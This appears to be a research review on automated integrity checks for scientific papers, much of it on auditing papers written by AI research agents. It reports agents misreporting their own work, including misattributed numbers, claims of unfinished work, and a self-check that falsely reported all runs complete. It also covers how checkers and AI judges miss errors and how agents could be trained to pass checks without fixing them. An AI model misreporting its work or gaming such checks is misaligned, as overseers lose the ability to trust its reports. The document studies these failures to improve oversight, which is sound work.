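A low rate of false flags can affect many authors. If 10% of flags are wrong and each paper gets five, about 41% of papers (1 − 0.9⁵) will receive at least one false flag, assuming the mistakes are independent. A false flag sent privately takes up a few minutes of the author's time, but a published one can look like an accusation.

The size of a mismatch does not reliably indicate how serious it is. Nuijten explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research* that typing a t-value of 1.5 instead of 10.5 makes a result look badly wrong, although the analysis may be fine. A p-value of .06 reported as below .05 is a much smaller discrepancy, but it makes her more suspicious that the value was deliberately rounded down.

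A flag should therefore state the calculation and its assumptions without suggesting a cause. For the invented paper, it could read:

> The text reports t(56) = 2.20, p = .01. For a two-sided test, that t and those degrees of freedom give p = .03. Please check all three numbers, and state whether you applied a correction or used a one-sided test.

This wording is more accurate than "incorrect p-value" and shows the author how to resolve the flag. Similarly, for a clean report, "Statcheck read 12 results and found no inconsistencies" is better than "no errors found". If the flag is public, the author's answer should appear beside it, and a flag that proves false should be removed.

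The wording of error reports also matters to readers outside research. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* (2025) warns that people may take large numbers of reported errors as proof that science is broken. A headline figure that counts wrong cross-references together with false conclusions makes that conclusion more likely.

### Metacheck and Kurate

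Metacheck is an open-source program that combines many checks, and users can choose which to run. Its web version accepts a PDF and returns a report within minutes. Metacheck can also follow the paper's links to its data and code, run the R and Python code in a closed environment without internet access, and compare the results with those in the paper.

Rerunning a paper's code on its data goes beyond an internal-consistency check, and it can settle questions that statcheck leaves open. If the invented paper's code produced t = 2.20 and p = .032, the printed p-value would need correcting. Rerunning works only if the authors have shared their code and data and the code still runs.

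Kurate (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) assesses medical studies for people who want to use their results. It first uses fixed rules to collect a paper and related documents, such as the trial's registration. Language models then extract information and link each judgement to the passage it is based on. Kurate scores the paper on criteria such as statistical power and selective reporting, then marks it as usable evidence, unusable, or in need of manual review.

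Kurate still leaves much of the work to people. Of 4,347 papers, it marked 225 as usable, excluded 2,287 and sent 1,835 (42%) to manual review. It is also weakest at extracting numbers, which a numerical check depends on. In tests on published trial results, it extracted 21 of 22 p-values correctly, but only 19 of 30 confidence intervals and 10 of 16 percentages. Some of these passages contained several numbers, so the expected answer was not always clear. A consistency check built on such extractions would still raise many false alarms unless it verified each number against the page.

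### The hours needed to confirm flags

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions, a checker raises five flags on each, and a person needs ten minutes to confirm or reject one:

$$10{,}000 \times 5 \times 10 \text{ minutes} = 500{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 8{,}300 \text{ hours}$$

If reviewing lasts six weeks, checking the flags would take about 35 people working full time. At $30 an hour, their work would cost $250,000, whereas the AI reviews would cost less than $10,000 at AAAI's price. A large conference could need more time than this example. ICML received 24,371 submissions in 2026, according to Jayaram and colleagues, and checking their flags at the same rate would take about 20,300 hours. The example assumes five flags per paper, which is close to the average of 4.66 that Bianchi and colleagues found, and ten minutes per flag, which is too short for many mathematical flags.

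A conference can reduce its staff's workload by changing who sees the flags or which flags they see. The table below assumes that one flag in five has executable arithmetic (code can repeat the calculation from numbers quoted in the paper). The last row also assumes that authors resolve half of these flags before submitting.

| Policy | Flags for staff to confirm | Staff hours | Author hours |
|---|---|---|---|
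| Staff confirm every flag | 50,000 | 8,300 | 0 |
| Only authors see the flags | 0 | 0 | 8,300 |
| Staff see only flags with executable arithmetic | 10,000 | 1,700 | 0 |
| Authors see every flag first, then staff see the remaining arithmetic ones | 5,000 | 800 | 8,300 |

Showing flags only to authors shifts the work to them without reducing it, but this takes each paper's authors just 50 minutes. They will often need less, because they know the paper and have the data. The disadvantage is that nobody checks whether they act on a correct flag.

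If staff check only the arithmetic flags, their hours fall by 80%. The reduction could be larger, because each of these flags comes with its calculation and may be quicker to confirm. At three minutes each, 10,000 flags would take 500 hours. But staff would not see any of the flags about faulty proofs or unsupported claims, some of which matter more than a wrong total.

The combined policy still shows authors those other flags and gives staff a manageable list. How much work it saves depends on how many flags authors resolve, and the half assumed here is a guess. A conference could measure the real share by running the same checker on the draft and the submitted version, then reading a sample of the changes to see whether authors had corrected the number that was wrong.

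## Tracing numbers in papers written by AI agents

Most of the checks described so far use only the paper. When an AI agent does the research, its code, logs and result files (its artifacts) are often available too, so a checker can look up where a number came from. This is useful because agents' papers often don't match the work the agents did.

Early evidence came from MLR-Bench, a 2025 test in which Chen, Xiong and colleagues gave agents open-ended machine-learning research tasks. They found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the tasks they gave to coding agents. That figure includes results that were invalid for reasons other than fabrication, so it doesn't show how often agents make numbers up.

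### How agents' papers fail an integrity check

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed test from October 2026. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own published or forthcoming papers. The subjects included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each attempted all 15 studies, producing 135 papers with their code and logs.

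The scientists also helped to write a rubric, a list of specific questions about each paper, which covers three conditions:

- **Integrity:** whether the paper describes the work truthfully. For example, reported values must trace to recorded outputs, and the described method must match the code.
- **Completeness:** whether the agent supplied all the required files and records.
- **Sufficiency:** whether the study meets the standard the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

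The agents knew these conditions in advance, and their instructions required numbers in the paper to trace to an entry in the logs. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times, and a question counted as passed only if it passed in at least three of the four judgements.

| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity question | Papers that passed at least 90% of them | Average share of integrity questions passed |
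|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Only one passed both integrity and completeness, and none met the scientist's standard.

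The pass mark is strict, since each paper had to pass all of its roughly 18 integrity questions. Overall, papers failed only 20% of the questions. The six agents at the bottom of the table would have failed even with a pass mark of 90%, because none of their papers reached it.

Of the 114 failing papers, 90 described something different from their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. Only two presented results typed into the program as if the program had calculated them.

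An agent can falsely claim that its work is complete even after checking it. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of models in two settings, but its launch script included only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but based it on the same incomplete list. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.

Lee and colleagues compared the automated grading with the opinions of the scientists, who each read three anonymous papers written in response to their own proposal. The grading agreed with all 41 of their judgements about whether a paper had achieved its goal. This agreement supports the grading of scientific aims but doesn't test the integrity verdicts. A different judge also passed more papers.

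### Misattributed numbers and numbers with no source

An integrity check can fail because an agent invented a result or because it described a real one wrongly. To distinguish the two, Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke down the released judgements by question. Questions about whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, and questions about whether numbers could be traced failed 38%. Questions about hard-coded values failed 1% of the time, and questions about selective reporting 5%.

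Many of the mismatches were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. They could trace 158 of these to the right entry in the agent's files. The other 53 were unsupported. Of these, 47 were misattributed, meaning they appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and six did not appear at all. The sample had a larger share of easily traced numbers than the papers as a whole. After the researchers weighted the results to correct for this, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

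These are some of the misattributed numbers:

| What the paper reported | Where the number appeared in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of the error in a different run |
| A fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline method |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run, or a different error measure |
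| An error of 0.144 for a control condition | The result of a different condition |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A log line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

Agents may have invented many of the 53 unsupported numbers, even though 47 of them match a value in the result files. Large result files contain so many values that an invented number will often match one by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this risk by shifting reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, which made them wrong. About 88% of the shifted numbers still matched a value in the files, almost the same as the 89% of unsupported numbers that did.

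The kind of match is better evidence of whether the agent misattributed a number or invented it. An agent could easily confuse a standard deviation with its mean, or a baseline's result with the proposed method's. If a multiplier matches only a timing line, the match is more likely to be a coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe only a few matches of that sort, so misattribution is probably common, but the share of invented numbers could be higher than six in 53. It could also be lower, because the agent may have calculated some of the numbers missing from the files while writing and never saved them, or taken them from an earlier publication.

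Other audits have traced wrong numbers to specific runs. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) examined papers by AI Scientist-v2, an agent from Sakana AI. One paper reported a score of 25.39, but the program the agent had selected scored 22.79. The reported score came from a separate experiment in which the agent had removed a component to test its effect. In four of the seven papers with a wrong score, the model writing the paper had seen results from every stage of the work and picked a favourable one from the wrong stage.

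The same failure occurs outside research. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about US company filings. One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra's answer was 256 shares. It had copied this number correctly from a filing, but those shares belonged to only one member of the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

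Zhu and colleagues checked separately whether a number matched the cited source and whether it referred to the right company, quantity, period and unit. Of the claims that failed at least one check, 68% to 82%, depending on the agent, had the right digits but the wrong meaning. Excluding correct calculations from the wrong inputs, the range is 54% to 72%. Chance matches are much less of a concern here because the agents had to cite their sources. Most answers were correct, and these errors of meaning affected 5% to 15% of all claims checked.

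### Why consistency checks and simple searches miss them

Suppose an AI agent ran the invented image-labelling study and trained two classifiers, one on labels from annotators who saw explanations and one on labels from annotators who didn't. Its paper reports an accuracy of 82.5%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 for the first classifier, but the agent copied all three numbers from the second classifier's results.

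The three scores are consistent because they come from the same run, so mlscorecheck would accept them. If the agent copied the accuracy into the abstract, comparing the abstract with the table would also reveal no error. The only mistake is the name of the classifier, and no other number in the paper depends on it.

Searching the agent's files for 82.5% doesn't help either, because the number is there. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, a search for the value alone accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It found the traceable numbers too, so a match was almost no evidence that a number was supported. A useful check therefore has to trace a number to the run or calculation that produced it.

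### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It uses fixed rules and no language model.

The program first collects every decimal, percentage and number in scientific notation from the paper's source text. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit, which would match too many things. For each remaining number, it saves the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.

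It then collects numbers from the agent's result files and logs, along with their labels. It ignores code, notes and copies of the paper, because a number the agent typed into its notes doesn't show that an experiment produced it. Each number from the paper then goes through four steps:

1. **Match the value.** The program looks for every file entry that rounds to the printed number. For a percentage, it also tries the equivalent fraction, so 8.04% can match 0.0804. It ignores matches in bulk data, such as long lists of raw measurements.
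2. **Compare the words.** It counts how many words the number's context in the paper shares with each matching entry's label and file name, and keeps the best score.
3. **Try nearby wrong values.** It repeats the first two steps for up to ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with a slightly different number. The decoys differ from the printed number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in either direction.
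4. **Give a verdict.** It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy. If it finds the value but can't certify it, it calls the number "unattributed". If it finds no usable match, it calls the number "untraced".

If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set of words attached to the file entry, the score in the second step is

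$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The numerator is the number of shared words, and the denominator lowers the score when either the context or the entry contains many words that the other lacks. For example, if the context has eight words, the entry has five and they share three, there are ten different words in total and the score is 3/√(10 × 8), or about 0.34.

One of the papers reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain of particles. Two file entries matched that value. The better match was 0.87487, whose label consisted of the words "half", "chain", "entropy" and "bits". It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified the number. The human annotator also judged it traceable.

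Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result of a method for processing sensor data. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would have accepted it. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program left the number unattributed. The annotator agreed that it came from the wrong source, but a few more shared words could have changed the program's verdict.

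The word comparison and the decoys protect against different mistakes. In the labelled sample, requiring a word-comparison score of at least 0.12 raised the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not raise it further, but they help the program reject invented numbers. It certified 1.3% of the deliberately wrong values with the decoys and would have certified 18.9% without them.

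### What a certificate is worth

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before anyone labelled a number. Across both of their samples, 78 of the 85 numbers the program certified were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% interval 84% to 97%). Precision here is the share of certificates that are right, because the program confirms numbers instead of flagging errors.

After weighting, the program certified only 23% of the reported results in the second sample, which came from papers the team had not used during development. It found about a third of the traceable results.

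Of the 126 numbers it left uncertified in the two samples, 80 were traceable, so treating a missing certificate as a sign of misconduct would be wrong more often than right. It missed some traceable numbers because the sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the overlap between its words and the correct label. It missed others because the files contained a dense grid of similar results, so the decoys matched equally well, or because a vaguely labelled log line scored higher than the correct entry.

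A certificate shows only that a recorded result has the right value and a label resembling the paper's description, so it also doesn't show that the experiment was sound. In the invented study, two runs could have labels that differ by a single word, and the program might then certify a number copied from the wrong run.

### Adding a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the written labelling guide, each number in its context and the three best matches from the files. The model recognised 95% of the traceable numbers across all 211 results but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The fixed rules accepted only seven of all 53 unsupported numbers.

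The next table covers the 129 results not used to develop any of the methods, of which 94 were traceable. The fixed rules appear to find more of the traceable results here than in whole papers because the sample deliberately included many numbers that the rules had certified.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Accepted numbers that were traceable | Traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
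| Fixed rules | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Both of the last two methods agree | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

When the fixed rules and the language model both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. When only the model accepted it, the number was traceable 80% of the time. An auditor could therefore accept the numbers that pass both tests and use the model's other answers to decide which to check by hand first.

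### Comparing agents by certified numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the fixed rules on 99 of the 135 submissions. Most of the other 36 had result files that were too large to process. On average, the program certified 76% of the numbers in a paper by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in one by GPT-5.6 Sol, but 8% to 17% in papers by the other seven agents. The GPT-6 Astra average is based on only four papers.

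Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the program found about half of the labelled traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined. Their own results cast doubt on this. If 76% of an agent's numbers receive a certificate and 92% of certificates are right, the program must be finding at least 70% of that agent's traceable numbers, about twice its overall rate. Some of the gap may therefore reflect clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files rather than more accurate papers.

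The two methods disagreed widely on Claude Opus 5.5. It passed 90% of the integrity questions, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge had only two or three questions about traceable numbers per paper, so it probably checked the main results but not most of the other numbers. A manual check of 14 uncertified numbers found some that were traceable and some that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. Neither score alone is a good measure of how many of this agent's numbers are wrong.

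### Reading and rerunning the code

A correctly traced number can still be misleading if the code didn't do what the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, which uses language models to audit a paper for such mismatches in two stages.

In the first stage, ReAgent lists the paper's claims about methods, data, settings and results, finds the corresponding code and looks for differences. In the second, it runs the experiments and compares the output with the reported results. It may repair a file path or install missing software, but it may not change the method.

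Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on AutoSOTA, a collection of 188 code repositories from an automated research system, but could use only 96. Of the other 92, 79 had unavailable data or an unavailable trained model, ten had no source code and three had no report. The results therefore don't cover the papers behind those 92 repositories, which may contain more or fewer problems than the rest.

Manual checks found that the code and the report disagreed in 28 of the 96 repositories. The most common problem, found in ten repositories, was a method that differed substantially from its description. Seven let information from the test data leak into the training or tuning of the model, which inflates its score. Only one had hard-coded results, and none used a fabricated dataset.

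Rerunning the code reproduced the reported results in 33 repositories, but eight of them still contained a mismatch between the code and the report. For example, one report credited an improvement to one way of adding information to a model, but the code used a different technique. Rerunning the code would not have revealed this, because the code worked and gave a valid result. ReAgent's first stage detected seven of the eight cases.

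ReAgent did better than the two alternatives Shen and colleagues tested, but it still raised many false alarms. Each flag in the table is a repository where a system found at least one mismatch by reading the code. The flag counts follow from the published accuracy and recall.

| System | Repositories flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier auditing method, adapted to this task | 94 | 28 | 30% | 100% |
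| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 66 | 19 | 29% | 68% |
| ReAgent | 39 | 23 | 59% | 82% |

ReAgent's verdict on whether a result could be reproduced was correct in 91% of repositories. Both of its verdicts were correct in 71%, compared with 35% for Codex. All three systems used GPT-5.4, so a newer model might do better.

A failed rerun doesn't prove that a result is false either. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent obtained only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the experiment. It correctly marked the result as "blocked" instead of "mismatched".

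### Recording the evidence during the work

Tracing a number afterwards is difficult because the checker has to guess which result the agent meant. An agent can prevent this guesswork by recording the source when it writes the number. In the invented study, it could store the accuracy under the name of the run and have a script insert the value into the paper. That would prevent copying errors and let readers look up the run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values from result files would remove most of the misattribution they found. However, many agents already insert some values this way, and a script can still take a value from the wrong run.

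*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a more general record. If an agent wrote that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but its log showed a smaller gain, the record would link the claim to the log and mark it as contradicted. A reviewer could then search for contradicted claims without reading everything the agent had done. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, nobody had yet built the proposed checker.

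ScientistOne, the research agent that Meng and colleagues built at Google, already keeps links of this kind. While drafting, it tags each factual claim with its source, which can be a log line, a score file or a publication. Fixed rules check that the source exists and that the main score matches the best run. After writing the full text, the agent compares each claim with its source again and rewrites or removes any that fail.

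In 15 papers by ScientistOne, Meng and colleagues found 639 numerical claims, of which 627 (98%) matched the log line in their tag. Most of the 12 failures were extraction errors, such as treating the memory size of a graphics card as a result. But the test is fairly loose, because it allows a difference of 5%. An accuracy of 86% would pass even if the log line said 82.5%. The test also relies on the agent's own choice of log line, so if the agent reports and tags a number from the wrong run, the number will still match.

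Rerunning the code is a stronger test because it doesn't rely on the tags. Meng and colleagues did this for 12 papers by each of five agents. The reported score was correct in all 12 papers by ScientistOne, compared with five to 11 for the other agents. The described method matched the code in 14 of 15 ScientistOne papers, compared with three to 12 for the others. The one exception described a search guided by a language model, but the program never used one. The team that built ScientistOne ran this comparison and had to adapt the other agents to the tasks, so an independent test would be more convincing.

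*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the records back to the planning stage. Its system, XCIENTIST, writes a "validation contract" for each idea, specifying what the agent must build, what to compare it with and which files to produce. A separate validator inspects the output before the work continues.

The contract is useful because agents sometimes change a method while implementing it. In one project, XCIENTIST was supposed to improve an existing traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions. The first version replaced the model and performed worse. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the corrections. Without a record of the change, a reader could have taken the first result as evidence against an idea that the agent had never tested.

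Wang and colleagues audited claims from XCIENTIST and three other systems. They checked whether each claim matched its cited literature, its code or its experiments:

| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Could not be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) |

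The records helped mainly by letting auditors verify more claims. XCIENTIST had about the same rate of confirmed mismatches as EvoScientist, but auditors could settle 93% of its checks and only half of EvoScientist's.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the unverified claims. For the three other systems, 113 of the 172 claims were supported, 34 contradicted the evidence and 25 remained unresolved. Most of the unverified claims were therefore correct, but missing records had hidden some real errors. Human reviewers checked 20 of the audit's verdicts and kept 14. They changed the other six in favour of the claim, and in five of those cases they had found records that the automated audit lacked.

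### Detecting fabricated tables without the files

An author who invents results can withhold the files, so in *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for signs of fabrication in the tables themselves. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers about language technology with realistic but invented results, and compared them with 1,012 recent papers by people. When three doctoral students tried to pick out the invented tables among 50 by eye, they did only moderately better than guessing.

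A language model can easily imitate the headings and row labels of a real table, but it has more difficulty inventing numbers that look like experimental results. To use this difference, TAB-AUDIT hides a table's numbers and measures how well a small language model predicts the remaining words. It then measures how well the same model predicts the digits alone. In fabricated papers, the digits tend to be unusually hard to predict compared with the words.

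TAB-AUDIT combines this signal with simpler ones. Invented tables contain more repeated values and more columns that rise or fall steadily. Real tables more often contain numbers that are the difference or percentage change between neighbouring numbers, as they would if researchers had compared methods with a baseline. A classifier trained on these signals gives each paper a score.

Huang and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 5% of genuine papers. At that setting, TAB-AUDIT detected 93% of the papers written by GPT-4o but only 22% of those written by GPT-5.2, which it had not seen in training. Both models are now old, and the method may work even less well on papers by newer ones.

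A 5% false-alarm rate is also high if fabrication is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submissions contain tables invented by a model like GPT-5.2. TAB-AUDIT would flag about 22 of them and, at the false-alarm rate measured on that test, about 535 genuine papers. Only about one flag in 25 would be correct. Huang and colleagues recommend using the score only to choose papers for manual review, never as evidence of misconduct.

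TAB-AUDIT probably can't detect misattributed numbers. If an agent swaps the results of two real experiments, all the digits in the table still come from real measurements, and only the agent's files can show that they are in the wrong rows.

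## Using automated checks to oversee AI research at scale

Scalable oversight means keeping human supervision effective when AI systems produce more work, or harder work, than people can read. Into the Unknown, which tested nine research agents, shows why this is difficult. Most of the 135 papers misdescribed the work behind them, and finding that out required going through code and logs. Automated checks can help people supervise such research if the checks cost much less than a full human review, cover the failures that matter, avoid repeating the agents' mistakes, and stay informative once authors know how to pass them.

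### Machine hours and human hours

Lee and colleagues report that the agents took 1,942.81 hours to produce the 135 papers and that grading them took 62.95 hours. On average, each paper took 14.4 hours to produce and 28 minutes to grade, so grading took about 3% as long as production. At that ratio, a laboratory could feasibly grade everything its agents write.

The 3% excludes the human work that went into preparing the grading. Ten scientists specified what a successful study had to show and made 112 edits to task descriptions and rubrics that Claude Opus 5 had drafted. Each rubric then applied to nine papers, because nine agents attempted every problem. In ordinary research, a new rubric might apply to only one.

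The grading also covered only a few numbers in each paper. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues processed contain 14,577 checkable numbers, or about 147 each. Their program certifies a number when it can match that number to the right entry in the agent's files. It certified 23% of the results in one sample, and at that rate about 113 numbers per paper would still need another kind of review. The published rates for each agent, weighted by how many numbers each agent reported, average about 15%, which would leave about 125 per paper.

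The amount of checking also depends on which agent wrote the paper. On average, papers by GPT-6 Astra contained 28 checkable numbers and papers by Claude Opus 5 contained 236.

A language model can shorten the list. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 129 results people had already labelled. Their counts imply that it rejected 22 of the 72 results the program had left uncertified, and that 19 of those 22 were unsupported. It also rejected five certified results, all unsupported. The table applies these rates to a paper with 147 numbers and assumes a person needs two minutes to trace each one.

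| What a person checks | Numbers per paper | Hours for 1,000 papers | Share of unsupported numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number | 147 | 4,900 | 100% |
| Numbers without a certificate | 125 | 4,200 | about 96% |
| Numbers the model rejects | about 40 | 1,300 | about 66% |

With the model's help, eight people could check 1,000 papers in a month, a job that would otherwise take about 30 people, but they would miss a third of the unsupported numbers. These estimates are rough because the labelled sample is small, the two minutes allowed for tracing each number is a guess, and some of the 147 numbers per paper are settings that need no tracing.

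### What each kind of check can reach

Some failures are visible in the document, such as an impossible mean or a total that doesn't match its parts. But graders could find the most common integrity failures in Into the Unknown only by comparing the paper with the code or the logs. The same was true of a less common failure, found in 23 papers, in which the agent used test data while developing its method. This inflates the results without making any numbers in the paper inconsistent.

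Detecting other failures requires judging the experiment itself. Lee and colleagues' judge found the analysis or explanation inadequate in 104 papers, and 83 papers missed the scientific targets the scientist had set.

Automated grading is less reliable for such judgements. The scientists who read some of the papers raised 133 points about major weaknesses, and the grading covered and agreed with 78% of them. It covered and agreed with only 48% of their 73 points about scientific quality and impact. The comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, so it measures how often the grading missed a fault but not how often it objected to sound work.

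Checks on artifacts also fail when the artifacts are missing. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. The agents had known from the start that they had to provide, among other things, a timestamped plan written before the evaluation and a training log for each run. But a missing file is easy to detect, so a laboratory or journal can refuse a paper until the file arrives.

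A check of a published text can't cover what its authors left out. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models, for example, has a public and an internal version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was able to read the internal one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presents METR's assessment of one section, based solely on the internal version, so the reviewers couldn't check anything that version omitted. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

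Another part of the same report shows how an omission can change the meaning of a number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The statements are compatible, but someone who read only the public version would be more confident that the speed-up was below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, and also concludes that the company's models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

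An outside auditor with private access can close part of this gap, but everyone else then has to trust the auditor. Brinsa reports that, in a related assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

### When a model checks another model's work

GPT-6 Astra, the official judge in Into the Unknown, also competed as an agent and came first. To test whether the verdicts depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubrics. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, whereas the official judge had passed six. The next table shows the average share of integrity questions that papers failed.

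| Who made the agent | Papers | Failed, GPT-6 Astra judging | Failed, Claude Opus 5.5 judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of downloadable models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put the three groups in the same order. Since a model from a rival company also ranked OpenAI's agents first, favouritism probably doesn't explain their lead. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with so few papers this could be chance. It also ran in different software from the official judge, so the model itself may not explain the whole difference.

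The number of passes doubled partly because a paper had to pass every integrity question. If a paper has a 95% chance of passing each of 18 questions, and the answers are independent, its chance of passing all of them is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. A slightly more lenient judge that passes the paper on each question 98% of the time would raise this to about 70%.

Some of the difference may also be noise. When Lee and colleagues had each judge grade another 52 papers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict every time for 87% of the papers, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 69%. In the 30-paper comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 had graded 26 papers just once. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient on seven of the eight papers where the judges disagreed. It also marked fewer individual questions as failed, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain.

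Nobody has checked the disputed answers by hand, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate. For now, integrity pass rates are better for comparing agents scored by the same judge than for estimating how many papers are honest.

A second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of the errors, and φ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The share that both miss is

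$$m^2 + \varphi\,m(1-m)$$

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4% when their misses are unrelated, 12% when the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 20% when they miss exactly the same errors. Misses can also be correlated when an agent checks its own paper, because a misunderstanding that caused an error can keep the agent from noticing it.

Agents often check their own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found this in 58. In one example, Claude Fable 5 miscounted the completed runs.

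A different model may avoid some of these shared mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research in which one model found errors that a reviewer based on the author's own model had missed. But the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence. This fits the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, where the choice of model affected error detection most. Replacing a strong checker with a weak one from another company could therefore make oversight worse.

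Fixed-rule code is less likely to repeat a language model's arithmetic mistakes, but it can't correct a number that the model extracted wrongly.

Developers already use their own models to review their safety work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of its assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review may find mistakes, but it is not independent evidence, because Claude is reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

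### Authors who run the checker first

If authors can run a checker before submitting, they will fix what it flags. Many of these fixes are real corrections. Fabrication also becomes harder, because an agent that invents a result has to make the text, tables, logs and code agree. If someone may rerun the code, doing the experiment could be easier than faking it.

The disadvantage is that a clean result becomes less informative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers seriously misreport their results, and a checker flags 70% of these and 10% of the other 800. In one case, authors never see the checker. In another, they revise every paper until it passes, but they correct the serious error in only half of the 140 flagged papers that have one. In the remaining 70, they change only what set off the flag.

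| | Authors don't run the checker | Authors run it first |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a serious error | 200 | 130 |
| Papers flagged after submission | 220 | 0 |
| Papers that pass | 780 | 1,000 |
| Papers that pass despite a serious error | 60 (7.7%) | 130 (13%) |

Running the checker first removes 70 bad papers. But a paper that passes is now more likely to be wrong, and the supervisor has no flags left to follow up. A pass would be as informative as before only if authors properly corrected about 88% of the flagged papers with serious errors.

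This problem is worse with AI agents than with human authors because an agent can revise and retry with little effort. A developer might also train agents to pass the checker, which would reward any change that removes a flag, whether or not it corrects the error.

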